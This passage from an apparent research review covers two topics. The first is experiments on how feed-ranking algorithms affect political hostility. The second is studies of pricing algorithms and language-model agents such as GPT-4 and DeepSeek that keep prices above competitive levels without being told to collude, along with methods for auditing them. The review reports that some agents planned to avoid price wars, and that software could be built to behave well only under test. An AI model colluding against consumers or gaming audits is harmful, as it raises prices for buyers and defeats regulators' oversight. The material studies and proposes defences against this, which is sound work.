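| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while reading the feed, also out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of change in US polarization. The changes in anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment.

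This is the clearest evidence that a feed's contents can affect how people feel about their opponents. The size of the effect is much less certain. A 23 per cent increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91 per cent cut, when it should have had about a quarter of the effect if feelings responded in proportion to exposure. The added posts may have had an especially strong effect because the extension chose ones that fitted the reader's politics, or the estimates may be imprecise.

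The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, but reports on the version published in *Science* in November 2025 give different results. According to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. A company that kept whichever ranking produced the most activity would therefore tend to reject the calmer feed, even if nobody there cared about hostility.

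### Automated viewers on YouTube

To find out what people would have watched without YouTube's recommendations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used programs that log in and watch videos. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would learn the same tastes for all of them. Then they diverged:

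- One bot watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
- Another always took the top suggestion in the sidebar.
- The other two picked at random, one from the sidebar and one from the homepage.

The bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for viewers of centrist channels and grew with the number of far-right videos in the viewer's history. When the bot followed the top suggestion, the difference grew by about 0.003 on the researchers' partisanship scale for each far-right video. Thirty more such videos would increase it by about 0.09, slightly more than the standard deviation of all videos' scores (0.08).

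Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects users' preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. The experiment supports this for the next 60 videos. It can't show where the preferences came from, because the people behind the histories had been seeing YouTube's recommendations all along, and the bots replaying those histories had no tastes that could change. The bots also went through videos faster than real viewers do, and the results apply only after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content.

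### Do platforms steer towards division?

These results seem to conflict largely because they measure different things: what a feed contains, how people feel about their opponents and what they think about policy. Twitter's engagement ranking promoted hostile content in early 2023. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment that summer, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed did not measurably increase hostility towards the other party, but it did shift opinions on policy and current events.

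The two results are compatible. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, and such feelings may fade. The algorithm also made entertainment 21.5 per cent more common in feeds. Piccardi and colleagues almost eliminated one kind of post and left the rest alone, which was a far more concentrated change than in either of the other studies.

An algorithm may have influenced people even if experiments find no effect from switching it off, because people may still follow the accounts they found and hold the opinions they formed while it was on. Leaving a platform altogether may have different effects from switching off its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. During the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the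 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Showing people more content from the other side has no consistent effect either. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which it reduced polarization and another in which it increased polarization.

The evidence supports the claim that engagement ranking on Twitter favoured angry and partisan posts. It gives much weaker support to the claim that ranking makes whole populations more hostile, and hardly any to the claim that platforms aim to divide people, since favouring such posts could be a side effect of seeking engagement. YouTube's recommendations seem not to have had this side effect in the period that Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied, as they were milder than what partisan viewers chose for themselves.

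### How far can a platform move people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's ability to change the behaviour of the people who use its platform:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here u is one of N participants, and z(u) is whatever we choose to measure about that person under the current algorithm. z_f(u) is what the same measurement would be if the firm took action f, such as adopting a new ranking. The function dist gives the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. The firm's *performative power* P is the average change under the most powerful action available. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that no action's effect exceeds.)

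Suppose three users of the invented video platform watch 30, 20 and 10 minutes of outrage a day. If the company put calm videos first, they would watch 20, 20 and 5 minutes, an average change of 5 minutes. If it put angry videos first, they would watch 42, 26 and 10 minutes, an average change of 6 minutes. If these are the only two actions available, the company's performative power over outrage is the larger change, 6 minutes a day.

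Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate learning, which fits a firm's predictions to people as they are, from steering, which also changes people so that the predictions come true. They prove that steering can reduce the firm's average prediction error by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L measures how sensitive the error is to changes in the data. A firm with little performative power therefore has little reason to steer. Competition can reduce this power to zero, as it does in a simple model of two firms that offer perfect substitutes.

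P is the maximum effect across the platform's possible actions, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues derive such a bound from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display. Advertisements in second position received 0.0233 clicks per display on average, so the move raised clicks by 21 per cent. Treating this as a bound on the platform's power assumes that what one person sees does not affect what others click on.

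The same reasoning applies to the reranking experiment on X. Adding hostile posts cooled participants' average feelings towards the other party by 2.48 degrees. X could have reordered their feeds in the same way, so its performative power over those feelings within a week was at least about 2.5 degrees, though the confidence interval extends down to 0.2.

The measure works equally well for the people or programs that make the content. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, adds that investigators can use it to ask whether a platform could cause a certain change or to quantify the effect of an action it has already taken. The measure is practical because investigators don't need to know the firm's objective, but for the same reason a high value can't show that the firm or anyone else was pursuing the outcome.

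A change in performative power over time could suggest a group-level goal. If AI agents, users and the ranking algorithm jointly kept outrage high, the company could lower it for a few days but not for long. Its performative power over outrage would then be large in a short experiment and small in a long one. Fixed tastes among users could produce the same decline, so the decline would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of a group-level goal.

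### Did anything make up for the change?

| Study | What differed | For how long | Whose response it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Two feeds, compared side by side | One moment per survey | Nobody's |
| Guess and colleagues | The order of some users' feeds | Three months | Those users' |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Some users' feed setting | Seven weeks | Those users', including whom they followed |
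| Piccardi and colleagues | The position of hostile posts | Seven days | Those users' |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | What a bot watched | 60 to 120 videos | The recommender's |

Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough. But their exposure to these posts stayed 91 per cent below the control group's, so they evidently did not go looking for them. A week may be too short for a habit of looking for them to form. The extension also received X's original feed before reordering it, so a longer study of this kind could check whether X started sending more hostile posts to people who were seeing fewer.

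On X, the effects of the algorithm seemed to persist after people switched it off. These people kept following the conservative accounts they already followed, but they did not follow more to make up for the loss, so the persistence doesn't show that the system was defending a goal.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to testing the recommender for a goal. In a second experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to videos that a moderate user had watched. If YouTube's recommender had been trying to keep people on far-right videos, it should have kept recommending them after the switch. Instead, they almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 or 40 videos, however long the earlier history. A few remained on the homepage for at least 90 videos, and more did so after a longer history, which suggests that older viewing continues to affect the homepage for some time.

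They also cite a case in which users did make up for a blocked route. After the right-wing social network Parler shut down, overall consumption of conspiratorial content hardly changed, because users found it elsewhere on the web. Participants held this goal, since the users wanted the content, although an observer who treated the web as one system might say that the web had got around an obstacle.

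Facebook's emergency measures were not designed as an experiment, but they may be the most informative case because they changed the ranking for the whole platform. Bagchi and colleagues found that news from trustworthy sources gained views relative to news from untrustworthy ones from 3 November 2020 until 8 March 2021. Untrustworthy publishers and their readers apparently did not find a way to recover their share of views during those four months, which is weak evidence against the idea that Facebook as a whole was steering towards misinformation. The later reversal isn't evidence of a workaround, since Meta withdrew the measures itself, for the sake of growth according to some employees. However, there was no control group, and the data cover only links that users had shared at least 100 times, so they exclude rumours that spread without links.

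Most of these studies were designed to measure effects, and they do this well because they change individual users' feeds and leave the rest of the platform as it was. This also makes them poor tests for a group-level goal. Suppose the invented video platform showed fewer outrage videos to one user in a thousand. The AI agents' view counts would hardly move, so the agents would have no reason to write angrier titles, and those users' friends would keep sending the same clips. The experiment could accurately measure how much less outrage those users watched, but it would find no compensation, even on a platform that would fully restore the old level if everyone's feed changed.

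## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high together?

Researchers can change anything in a simulated market, unlike on a live platform, and they know that each seller's algorithm is designed to maximise its own profit. The possible group goal is the sellers' joint profit, which researchers can calculate. Pricing is therefore the clearest available test of whether machines jointly pursue a goal that nobody gave any of them.

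### Two sellers and two prices

Suppose two firms sell similar products to 100 potential customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. When one product is much cheaper, most customers buy it, a few stay loyal to the more expensive one, and some buy neither. The table shows one firm's profit in each period.

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.47 | 22 | 37 |
| Firm charges 1.92 | 12 | 34 |

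A firm earns more at the lower price whatever its rival does. If both firms act on this, they end up at 1.47, the *competitive price*, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the *monopoly price*, which raises the firms' joint profit by about half. A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the competitive price.

Firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high with a *reward-punishment strategy*. Each charges the high price as long as the other does, and responds to a cut by charging low prices for a while. If one firm charges 1.92, the other's most profitable cut is to 1.66, which earns it 41 instead of 34. If both firms then charge 1.47 for a single period, the firm that cut its price earns 22 instead of 34. It gains 7 from the cut and then loses 12, so its total profit is lower than if it had kept its price high.

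Many economists call high prices collusion only if a scheme like this supports them. Others use *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for any prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without being designed or told to collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating the two, and much of the dispute about pricing algorithms depends on the difference between them.

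### What the algorithms learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put pairs of algorithms into this market and let them learn by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, in which an algorithm keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm revises one entry:

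new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest entry for that situation. The number δ, usually 0.95, discounts future profits, and α, here 0.15, sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.92 last time, and the table's entry for a cut to 1.66 is 660. The algorithm tries the cut and earns 41, but the best entry in the new situation is only 600, so the estimate for the cut falls slightly, to 0.85 × 660 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 600) = 653. The algorithm chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest entry.

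Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and usually stopped a session once neither algorithm's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result with a *profit-gain index*:

Δ = (achieved profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the example, an average profit of 32 would be a profit gain of (32 − 22)/(34 − 22), or 83 per cent. Across a wide range of settings for learning and exploration, the algorithms' profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the settings the researchers examined most closely, it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

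Two controls suggest that these prices depended on the sellers' ability to respond to each other. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a rival's price cut, made only modest gains. So did algorithms that gave little weight to future profits. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the gain was 16 per cent, and the coarse list of available prices could account for most of that.

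In the best-known experiment, researchers waited until two pricing algorithms had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. After that, both went back to the strategies they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both prices then rose to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent, and more than 95 per cent of such cuts were unprofitable.

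After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment followed by forgiveness, and would be unlikely if prices were simply returning to a stable level.

### Punishment or poor learning?

A price drop followed by a recovery can have causes other than punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several criticisms of the punishment account. Abada and Lambin blame imperfect exploration, which keeps the algorithms from learning that undercutting would be profitable. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that neither punish nor form an equilibrium can produce the same drop and recovery. They concluded that a proper test would have to check every way one seller could deviate.

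Banchio and Mantegazza describe a mechanism that needs no punishment, which they call *spontaneous coupling*. Suppose two algorithms happen to charge the high price at the same times and the low price at the same times. Each earns 34 from the high price and 22 from the low one, so it estimates that the high price is better. But in the table above, the low price earns more whichever price the rival charges. The error persists because each algorithm updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a proof that high prices do not survive if the algorithms update their estimates for every price after every period. They would then learn that a price of 1.47 would have earned 37.

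Calvano and colleagues replied in later work by separating *genuine* collusion, which is sustained by punishment, from *spurious* collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. They count their own result as genuine because the algorithms respond to price cuts and because prices fall when the algorithms give less weight to future profits. They count high prices that come from over-optimistic starting estimates as spurious.

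The distinction matters in practice if firms would soon abandon software that misses easy profits, as Calvano and colleagues expect. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the assumption that an algorithm must be poor if it reaches high prices without threats.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market and reproduced the drop and recovery. They then switched learning off and tried other disturbances. Their index compares prices instead of profits, but it also runs from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level.

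| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Play against a seller that stays at the high price until somebody undercuts it, then charges the competitive price for ever | 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods |
| Swap partners between pairs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the partner's fixed strategy | It earned 17.5% more, on average, than the algorithm's own strategy |

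They also traced where each pair would go from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same prices or short cycle of prices. Such a pair returns to high prices after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned in 70 per cent of trials, though more slowly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms never try the profitable deviations.

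The first result is weak evidence because, as the authors accept, a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual price would also punish an increase. Swapping partners shows that the habit is specific to the pair, but a real scheme of punishments could also be specific to two sellers who had learned it together. The calculation of the best plan is the most important test, because a threat that deters undercutting should leave no profitable way to undercut.

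Even so, the simplest kind of cheating, a one-period price cut, lost money in 92 per cent of these pairs too because of the partner's response. In five further pairs, trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent, which was less than before but still substantial. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their sessions neither algorithm could improve on its play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this check covered only single departures from a strategy, not whole plans. If they have misread it, the two studies disagree about how often an algorithm could earn more by playing differently, and five pairs are too few to resolve the disagreement.

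Better learning doesn't always bring prices down. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms in the same market. In some runs they reached high prices much faster than Q-learning does, and each algorithm's strategy was a best response to the other's, so those runs are hard to dismiss as a failure to optimise. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learning with enough random exploration showed no collusion, so neither result holds for pricing algorithms in general.

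### Locking in a price by luck

High prices can also last without any punishment because of the order in which the algorithms happen to try things. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove this for Q-learning with any number of sellers. In the simplest case every entry in every table starts at zero:

1. While exploring, all the sellers happen to charge the same high price.
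2. Each earns a profit, so its entry for that price rises above zero. With two sellers at 1.92 and α at 0.15, the first revision raises it to about 0.15 × 34 = 5.
3. The sellers happen to keep choosing that price until exploration ends. The entries for all other prices are still zero.
4. From then on each seller charges the price with the highest entry, which is the only price it has ever tried.

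The sellers are now locked in at the high price because none of them has learned that undercutting would be more profitable. The proof assumes only one thing about the high price, that it makes a profit, so the same sequence of events could lock the sellers in at the competitive price instead. A seller that stays at the high price without a threat of retaliation is generally not in equilibrium, and Chica and colleagues accept that the collusion is spurious in Calvano and colleagues' sense.

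They also calculate a minimum probability of lock-in from this one path, which can be very small. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance that both pick a given price in the first period is only 1 in 225. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how often it explains the high prices in simulations. Nor does it rule out punishment, since the same kind of algorithm punishes undercutting for ever when it has other tables of estimates.

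### Sellers that run on language models

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods of training, which limits its use in a real shop. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In each period, a model received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, plus notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a machine, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

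Both versions of the prompt told the model to put the user's long-run profit first. One added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The researchers ran each version 21 times, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. Under the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level. Under the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain works out at about 55 per cent. When asked, models given the first prompt answered in all 20 trials that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt's wording seems to have changed what the models paid attention to rather than given them new information.

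Fish and colleagues repeated the first version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price. The profit gain was about 43 per cent, a smaller share of the available profit than with GPT-4.

To find out why, the researchers searched the models' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then tested whether these sentences affected prices. They rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set the next price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both experiments, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite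 directions. Plans to avoid price wars therefore help keep prices high, but each effect was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The evidence that the models punished each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that when a rival's price was lower by 0.10, a model with the first prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period. With the second prompt, it charged about 0.002 less. They consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller that simply made the most profitable reply to its rival's last price would also charge less, by about 0.04 in this market, so the models' small responses could be ordinary competition rather than punishment.

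### Different sellers, different prices

In these experiments, both sellers mostly used the same model with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
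|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Most differences between the sellers brought prices down, as economic theory predicts. Differences in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Variety among sellers therefore does not guarantee competition.

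How a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Models that set one price per period after reading the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Prices drifted down towards the competitive level when the models playing each other instead read a summary of their results every 25 periods and answered with a set of probabilities for different prices.

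When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two kinds of set-up, one model sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less and take its customers. The first then briefly cut its price to win some of them back before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost for long periods this way, even though the models were taking sales from each other.

High prices also appeared where sellers were very unlikely to be punishing each other for price cuts. UCB, a simple learning rule that favours options with high or uncertain payoffs, uses only a seller's own profits and ignores the rival's price. When two sellers both used UCB, their prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed). Most other standard learning rules ended up near the competitive price.

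Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, looked for ways to bring prices down. Garra first repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but with the second the average was below it. Garra then tried three remedies:

- A warning in the prompt lowered prices without bringing them down to the competitive level.
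- Deducting the damages that an overcharging seller could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level under the first prompt.
- Letting another active seller enter the market at random had the largest effect. It pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for such a market.

Warnings may work better on some models than on others, since Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini was sensitive to an instruction to avoid collusion. The success of the damages doesn't show whose profit the sellers were pursuing, because damages make high prices less attractive both to a seller that cares only about its own profit and to a pair that maximises its joint profit.

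### German petrol stations

The main evidence from real firms comes from Germany, where petrol stations gained wide access to pricing algorithms in 2017. Keppo and colleagues report that Stephanie Assad and colleagues found profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had only helped each station judge demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too. This suggests that the higher margins depended on how the algorithms responded to one another.

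The margins also rose gradually, which *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* takes as a sign that the algorithms were learning. The algorithms can't have learned the way Calvano and colleagues' did, because prices at these stations change about once an hour and a million periods would take 114 years. The firms could have trained their software beforehand, but Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that coordination learned with one partner transfers badly to another.

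The stations may also have used much simpler software. Theoretical work by Brown and MacKay, which Chica and colleagues cite, shows that simple pricing rules can raise prices without coordination. A station might match every price cut within minutes, which would leave its neighbours little reason to cut. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and we cannot determine from margins alone whether it learned to keep prices high or somebody programmed it to follow competitors' prices.

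### A joint aim or a shared outcome?

If two sellers were pursuing their joint profit, the one with lower costs should sell more and the other less, even if the less efficient firm then earned less than it would under competition. When Calvano and colleagues gave the algorithms unequal costs, the less efficient seller instead received a disproportionate share of the gain. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with equal costs to 71 per cent with the most unequal ones. A goal of maximising joint profit therefore predicts the high prices but not the way the sellers divided the market. The algorithms seem to have settled on prices that suited both of them, as we would expect of two learners that each pursue their own profit.

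Language models depart from maximizing joint profit in other ways. Under Fish and colleagues' first prompt, some pairs charged more than the monopoly price, which lowers their joint profit. When a model given the first prompt competed with one given the second, the model with the second prompt charged less and earned more at the other's expense.

The case for a joint aim is stronger if the aim is only to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues' pairs of algorithms returned to high prices after a forced cut, which reduced the profit of the seller that made it. When the researchers swapped partners and let the algorithms keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so high prices returned even after a participant was replaced. But new pairs with no earlier training also reach high prices,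 so the recovery may show only that this kind of learning tends to produce them.

The algorithms without memory provide a harder test. A seller that can't remember a price cut can't respond to it, so removing memory blocks one route to high prices. A pair that was steering towards high prices might have found another route, as the UCB sellers kept prices high without using each other's prices. Without memory, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms found no other route, and their prices fell almost to the competitive level. In this they resembled James's iron filings, which reach the magnet only when nothing blocks their usual path.

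The high prices in the lock-in theorem, in spontaneous coupling and among the UCB sellers are shared outcomes rather than a joint aim. No seller responds when the high price is threatened, and in the lock-in theorem the same process could equally well have produced a low price. Calvano and colleagues' pairs of algorithms come closer to a joint aim because each algorithm's response helps restore the high price, but they restore it only in the circumstances in which they learned to.

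The language models that avoided price wars are the most purposeful sellers in these experiments. Some wrote that they wanted to keep prices from falling, and inserting plans with this aim raised the prices they charged. But the participants themselves hold this aim, as a means to their own profit. Even if a pair of these models defended high prices against every obstacle, an observer could find the aim in their notes.

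## How do auditors tell collusion from accident?

An auditor of a real market, unlike a researcher who simulates one, sees little more than prices and sales. High prices may come from collusion, high costs, strong demand or software that learned badly. Economists have proposed two ways to separate these causes. One is to look for threats in how an algorithm responds to its rivals, and the other is to check whether a seller passed up profits it could have earned. Courts have instead mostly looked for evidence that people communicated.

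### Rewards and punishments

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, counts high prices as collusion only if a reward-punishment strategy supports them. For example, if firms persuaded a government to impose a minimum price, they would all charge more than the competitive price without colluding.

Prices that move together don't by themselves prove collusion. When two petrol stations raise their prices on the same day, crude oil may have become more expensive for both, or one station may have invited the other to follow. A court can't read the managers' minds to find out which happened. But if software sets the prices, an auditor can in principle inspect its strategy. The auditor can enter rival prices that nobody ever charged and see what price the software sets in response.

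Suppose each of two firms can charge only a high or a low price, and the algorithm remembers what both charged last time. The auditor then has four situations to test. The table shows how four different algorithms would respond to each.

| Last prices (own, rival's) | Punishes for one period | Copies the rival | Always high | Always low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High | High | Low |
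| High, low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Low, high | Low | High | High | Low |
| Low, low | High | Low | High | Low |

The second and fourth rows show the one-period punishment. In the second, the algorithm charges a low price after a rival cuts its price. In the fourth, it returns to the high price after both firms have charged the low one.

The test misses a seller locked in at the high price if it charges that price whatever its rival does. The auditor finds no punishment, but customers pay just as much. In the simplest case that Chica and colleagues analyse, the test result would be meaningless. The sellers have never encountered a price cut, so their estimates for that situation are all still zero, and the software's response depends on how it breaks ties. If it chose a low price, an auditor could mistake this for punishment.

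Competing sellers also respond to rivals, so they can be mistaken for colluding ones. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the most profitable reply to a rival's price cut of 0.10 is a cut of about 0.04. Harrington therefore doesn't suggest banning every algorithm that uses rivals' past prices, since sellers may need those prices to estimate demand. A good ban would have a high *likelihood ratio*, the probability that it covers a colluding algorithm divided by the probability that it covers a competing one. If it covered 80 per cent of colluding algorithms and 10 per cent of competing ones, the ratio would be 8. To find such a ban, Harrington proposes simulating many markets, looking for features that algorithms have only when prices end up high, and then forbidding those features to see whether prices fall.

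Access to the code may not be enough. An auditor can read a Q-learning algorithm's strategy from its table, but can learn little about how a deep neural network will behave from its code. The auditor can test either kind by feeding it invented prices, but can't try every combination of prices, costs and demand, and an algorithm that keeps learning may have changed since the period under suspicion. Harrington thinks it may be enough to vary only the rivals' prices under a representative sample of conditions. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) are more doubtful in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, pointing out that real inputs may differ from the auditor's and that a firm could design software to behave well only when tested, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

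### Regret as evidence

Hartline, Long and Zhang would instead audit the records of what an algorithm did in real trading. They consider a seller non-collusive if it responds to its market, including its rivals' prices, in roughly the most profitable way. They measure how far it fell short by its *regret*, the extra profit it would have earned by following a different rule on the same history.

Suppose a hotel in a business district charges 120 a night on the five weeknights, when demand is high, and 60 on the two weekend nights. Each occupied room costs it 10. The table shows what the hotel would sell and earn per night at each price, given what its rivals charged.

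| Price | Rooms sold, weeknight | Profit, weeknight | Rooms sold, weekend | Profit, weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 3,000 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 50 | 4,500 | 10 | 900 |
| 120 | 40 | 4,400 | 5 | 550 |

The hotel earns 5 × 4,400 + 2 × 1,500 = 25,000 a week. The best single price for the whole week is 100, which would earn only 24,300, so by that comparison the hotel has nothing to regret. But if it had charged 100 every time it charged 120, it would have earned 25,500. *Calibrated regret* uses this second comparison:

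calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ gives the profit from any price in that round, and T is the number of rounds. For each price, the rule σ either keeps it or replaces it with the same alternative every time it occurs. The hotel's best rule changes 120 to 100 and keeps 60, so its calibrated regret is 500/7, or about 71 a night.

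The auditor compares price by price because sellers know things the auditor doesn't, such as which nights are busy. Varying prices with demand is not collusion, and calibrated regret allows for it while still exposing a weeknight price that is too high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up, shows that the comparison with a single price can fail even when sellers know nothing extra. One seller can lead another to charge high prices much of the time while both earn at least about as much as they would have with any single price.

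A seller that is still learning will make mistakes, so the criterion requires only that its calibrated regret *vanish*, meaning that it approaches zero as the rounds accumulate. Vanishing regret can be taken as evidence of non-collusion for two reasons. First, known algorithms achieve it whatever the rivals do, so an honest seller can always comply. Second, if every seller achieves it, prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller could gain by replacing any price it charges with another. Two sellers at the monopoly price are not in such an equilibrium, because either could gain by undercutting the other.

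This audit can therefore detect sellers that the test with invented prices misses. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller that charges the monopoly price alongside its rival could earn 7 more a period by undercutting, so its regret is at least 7. This is true whether the seller keeps its price high to avoid punishment or because it never learned that undercutting is profitable.

The most debatable feature of the calculation is that it holds rivals' prices fixed. A far-sighted seller may refuse to undercut because it expects retaliation, and this may be its most profitable choice in the long run. Hartline and colleagues deliberately count such behaviour as collusion. In a 1988 case, the American judge Stephen Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices. That is a fair objection for human managers, but a firm can choose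 an algorithm that ignores those reactions.

### What the seller must record

The auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. So for each round, the seller records its price, its sales and the probability that the algorithm would choose each possible price. Suppose the hotel charges 100 on a randomly chosen tenth of weeknights and sells 50 rooms each time. The auditor divides each of those nights' sales by the probability of charging 100, which gives 50/0.1 = 500, and counts zero for the other weeknights. The average over all weeknights is 50 rooms, which is the correct figure for nightly sales at that price.

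The 2024 audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance in every round. Real sellers may rule out some prices, for instance 3.00 because they prefer 2.99. The 2025 version removes this requirement by having the auditor assume the worst about untried prices. The auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. A seller that always charged one high price would usually fail, since it has no data to show that a lower price would not have raised its profit.

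The audit needs a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues prove that it is reliable when the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π_min + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, α the accepted chance of error, p_max the highest price, r the permitted regret and π_min the smallest probability the seller gives to any price it uses. With ten prices, a 5 per cent chance of error, permitted regret of 5 per cent of the highest price and a smallest probability of 5 per cent, this comes to about 290 million rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the method suits busy online markets better than hotels.

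Auditors judge what happened, not the software. A seller who tossed a coin to decide between a colluding algorithm and a competing one would pass the audit if the toss came up for the competing one. A seller with a poor algorithm can fail without colluding. Hartline and colleagues consider such failures acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain.

### When the auditor does not know the costs

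Suppose the hotel's auditor doesn't know that a room costs 10 and thinks it might cost 30. At that cost, a weeknight price of 100 would earn 50 × 70 = 3,500, and 120 would earn 40 × 90 = 3,600. The hotel's weeknight price of 120 now looks best, and its weekend price of 60 still does, so calibrated regret falls to zero. The hotel passes, because the audit passes any seller whose regret is low for some plausible cost.

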